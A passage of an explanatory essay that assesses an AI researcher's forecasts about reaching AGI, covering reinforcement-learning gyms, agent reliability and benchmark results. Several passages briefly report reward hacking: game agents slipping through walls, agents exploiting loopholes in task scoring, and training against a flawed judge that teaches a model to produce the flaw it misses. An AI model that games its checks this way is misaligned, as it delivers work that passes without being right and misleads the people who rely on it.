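Luan bases his optimism on a view of how machines learn that he says he has held since 2020. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether a big enough model could reach AGI just by predicting the next word. Luan thought it would also need to learn by trial and error. He expects the remaining work to be expensive but does not think it requires a fundamentally new invention.

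### Imitation first, then practice

An LLM learns mostly by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded human behaviour, including written text. It is trained to give a high probability to the word a person actually wrote next. Luan told the podcast Unsupervised Learning that this penalises the discovery of new knowledge by definition, because new knowledge is not in the training text. That slightly overstates the case, because a model has to add up the lines of an unfamiliar invoice to predict the total, even if nobody has ever written down that sum. But imitation doesn't reward a model for processing invoices better than the clerks it copies.

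RL can surpass the clerks because the reward depends on the result. Luan's examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Go moves no human had seen before, and OpenAI's old game-playing agents, which learned to finish levels quickly by slipping through walls. But RL is hard to start. Suppose entering an invoice takes ten correct actions in a row and the screen offers 50 possible actions each time. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so it will almost never get a reward to learn from. Luan said that a system with no knowledge of the world would take forever to rediscover language and learn to file taxes.

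Combining the two methods avoids this problem. If imitation alone makes each of the ten actions right half the time, the agent succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which gives RL enough successes to learn from. Luan borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared training to working through a textbook. The model first reads the explanations, then studies worked examples, and finally does the exercises, which correspond to RL.

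This part of his case has held up well. In early 2025, Luan cited reasoning models, which combine the two methods, as confirmation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which copying alone could hardly have achieved.

### Marking the exercises

Mathematics suits RL because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Legal memos have no such check, so Luan would have a model grade them. He said that models have always been better at judging whether they did a good job than at doing one, and that RL exploits this gap by making a model try repeatedly until its work passes its own evaluation.

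Suppose a model drafts a contract clause correctly one time in ten, but can tell a good clause from a bad one nine times in ten. Out of 100 drafts, it will approve nine of the ten good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones, so half of the approved drafts are good. If training then makes the model write like the approved drafts, half of its next batch will be good, and another round will raise that to 90%.

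This only works if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always overlooks the same flaw, training will teach the model to produce it. LLM judges also tend to favour their own output. A lab can reduce the problem by training the judge on human preferences, which Luan said his team and others were trying to do.

Luan also expects skill at problems with checkable answers to carry over to problems without them, and thinks models are "better at generalizing than you think". He mentioned signs that skill carries over to somewhat fuzzier problems in similar fields, which is weaker evidence that it will carry over to law or medicine.

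### Gyms for office work

Luan's lab at Amazon built its gyms to provide this practice. As he described it to Heath, the model proposes a goal in simulated office software, tries to reach it, checks whether it has succeeded and gets a reward if it has. It might book a flight, design a machine part or calculate the depreciation on a van. Over many attempts it learns the consequences of its actions, which Luan called one of the big missing pieces for AGI. He again quoted Karpathy, who said nobody would train a tennis player by having them spend 99% of their time watching videos.

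Luan called this "self-play", after the way DeepMind's program improved by playing Go against itself. The comparison overstates what the gyms can do, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while accounting software will store a wrong depreciation figure. A gym therefore still needs a reliable way to judge the agent's work. Luan seems to have seen this as the unsolved part, since he told Heath that the next big change would be agents "without verifiable rewards".

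Setting good goals is also hard. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a test of agents on long computer tasks, and the lab tried having an LLM propose some of them. The proposals tended to rely on unrealistic files, string together unrelated operations and leave loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn full marks with a driving route. The lab ended up using the LLM only as a source of ideas, and trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. A gym can probably tolerate more bad tasks than a test can, because it has so many tasks. But an agent can learn to exploit loopholes in accounting software just as it can learn to slip through walls in a game, and the accounting loopholes would matter much more to a company.

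Luan said he was confident because he had looked at the open problems and estimated how hard each one was. He did not expect AGI to require a quantum computer or a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. He thought scale would be a major factor, but that the open problems still needed research. Gains from predicting text had become harder to get, and RL on checkable problems had become the next source of progress. He expected agents to follow. Few people are better placed to estimate how hard the open problems are, but outsiders cannot check his estimates without his list of problems.

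### Small errors in long jobs

An agent that is good at every part of a job can still fail because of one mistake. In August 2025 Luan told Heath that other companies' agents averaged about 60% reliability, that several businesses using Nova Act were getting more than 95%, and that his target was 99% or higher. These were his own figures, and he was selling Nova Act. The 60% figure looks fair, or even too high, because the best system that month on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of short computer tasks, scored about 61%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

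In the 93-step workflow that one of his customers automated, an agent with 99% accuracy at each step would finish only 39% of runs without a mistake. To finish 95% of runs, it would have to get about 99.945% of steps right, or make one error in roughly 1,800 steps. An agent that finished 60% of runs would be making one error in about 180 steps, so going from 60% to 95% means making about a tenth as many errors.

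This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects any. But a clerk who types the wrong total often notices before paying the bill. The table below is for an agent that makes an error on 1% of the steps in a 93-step workflow but fixes some of them before they do any damage.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Runs it finishes correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
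| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent could thus reach Luan's target without becoming more accurate at each step, if it caught nearly all of its mistakes. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* lists detecting and recovering from errors among the skills that gyms teach. An agent can't fix every error, though. It can't take back a payment that has already reached the wrong supplier, and if it has misread the company's expenses policy, it may get every claim wrong and see no problem when it checks them. In mid-2026, every model whose behaviour *OSWorld 2.0* analysed still spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and fixing mistakes.

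### Whether current models meet his definition

Agents have overtaken people on short tasks. OSWorld-Verified is a test of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. In July 2025 Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 44%. Yutori reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86%, and the best system built around a model reached 90%. But the median task in the original version of the test takes a person only about two minutes.

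The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should claim, and an inconsistency in the records requires it to ask the user a question. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available points but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The models that *OSWorld 2.0* compares by task length completed none of the tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

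Length explains only part of this. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks, which take about 30 steps each. When it took one action at a time, it averaged about 190 steps on the long tasks. If it had made errors at the same rate per step, it would have finished 0.835^(190/30), or about 32%, of the long tasks, but it finished 18.5%. The calculation is rough because the step counts are averages, but it suggests that the steps in the long tasks were harder. That fits XLANG Lab's diagnosis that the agents could click and type well but forgot instructions, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. These are mostly failures of planning and judgement, which Luan hoped practice in gyms would fix.

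Models improved quickly over the following months. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the points and fully completed 41.7% of the tasks. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%. Agents have also become much faster. In 2025, Luan complained that they took four times as long as a person. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the points at about 40 minutes per task. At the launch, OpenAI told reporters that the model often worked "at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

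A model with these scores can help with many computer tasks, which is all that Luan's August 2025 wording requires. It still falls short of doing "anything useful" that a person does, if doing a task means finishing it. Results on other tests are similarly mixed. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks on live websites. On APEX-Agents, another agent benchmark, the best model in June 2026 succeeded on its first attempt 49.6% of the time, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

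*OSWorld 2.0* is probably the closest of these tests to Luan's idea of counting useful office tasks, since its tasks include preparing documents, working with databases and analysing finances. It also gives some support to his complaint about benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each earned just under half of the points, but Opus 4.7 finished only 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13%. A finished task could still do harm, as when an agent uploaded a software project as asked but left a secret access key in it.

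The evidence is more favorable to Luan on his learning-speed test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model reasons in new situations, and OpenAI says Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. If that carried over to unfamiliar software, a model might learn the invoice job from about as many examples as a new employee needs. But Luan's test is about useful work, and a puzzle level is much shorter than a week's work in an accounts department.

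His milestone for agents is harder to judge. It is a training recipe that gets an agent to master any task within days. Astra's scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, suggest that labs can come close on tasks where a computer can check the result. The scores on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that they cannot yet do this for every task. A lab could reach the milestone well before outsiders heard of it, because it concerns what happens during training.

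### Nova Act and the forecast of a breakthrough

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made Nova Act generally available in December 2025. AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025) describes it as a service for repetitive browser work in which the agent can hand over to a human supervisor. Amazon (2025) reported 90% reliability on workflows built by early customers, below the more than 95% that Luan had given in August, though the two figures may cover different customers. An agent that completed the 93-step workflow 90% of the time would make about one error every 880 steps.

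Nova Act did reasonably well. CRN reported that when Luan left Amazon, he named Hertz and the password manager 1Password among the product's customers and said it had topped agent leaderboards such as REAL Bench. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* lists Nova Act among the few Nova products Amazon decided to keep.

Luan expected a "GPT for RL agents moment" by August 2026, which would have been a general jump in ability. Nova Act was not that moment, since AWS sells it as a tool for repeating workflows that developers have defined. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, released in December 2026, does not seem to have put the company ahead. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from across its own businesses, and it passed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

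Other companies came closer to the jump he described. The best score by a single model on OSWorld-Verified nearly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, which fits his timing. It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from gyms like his. Luan would claim some credit, since he wrote in his farewell post that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". Other companies' progress also fits his remark to Unsupervised Learning that a lead in one generation of AI had done surprisingly little to help companies win the next. On this evidence, he was roughly right about when agents would improve but wrong about Amazon's part.

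### Why AGI might change little at first

Luan does not think AGI would transform society overnight. On Unsupervised Learning, he predicted a "massive capability overhang", a gap between what AI can do and what society has learned to use it for. His reason was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

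Suppose an accounts manager spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that an agent can do ten times faster. Those tasks now take 2.4 hours, but meetings, phone calls and approvals still take 16 hours. The week's work takes 18.4 hours, so the whole job is only about 2.2 times faster. Even if the agent finished its tasks instantly, the job would be only 2.5 times faster. An unreliable agent saves less time because the manager has to check its work. If checking takes six hours, the week's work takes 24.4 hours and the job is only about 1.6 times faster.

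When the host, Jacob Efron, asked what would hold things up, Luan first said people, then also mentioned companies' processes, the design of good interfaces and social acceptance. He said that if a model invents a better way of doing something, people still have to decide that it is better. Amazon's spending suggests he has a point. GeekWire reported in July 2026 that AWS is putting $1 billion into placing engineers with businesses that are building agents. AWS would have little reason to do this if customers could easily manage on their own.

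Cost was another obstacle in 2026, though it was shrinking. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 and finished about a fifth of the tasks, or roughly $350 per completed task. A person paid $40 an hour would cost about $64 for a task of median length. Sai, an agent from Simular, cost $15.70 per attempt and finished 28% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev, or about $56 per completed task. Neither agent's figure includes the time needed to check which attempts had failed.

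Some of Luan's experience at Amazon points the other way. He told Heath that teams across the company were eager to use his lab's agents, and that a main bottleneck had been that the agents weren't available outside the United States. In that case, people were ready to use the agents before they could get them. But as Amazon employees, they may have been unusually keen on new software.

Amdahl's law also gives his conclusion less support as AI gets closer to his definition of AGI. The law treats the slow part of the job as fixed, but a model that could do anything useful on a computer could also take over much of the scheduling, reporting and software set-up that slow companies down. New firms could organise around agents from the start and avoid many of the old approvals. Delays that depend on people's consent or on physical work would remain, and could still last for years in hospitals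 and courts.
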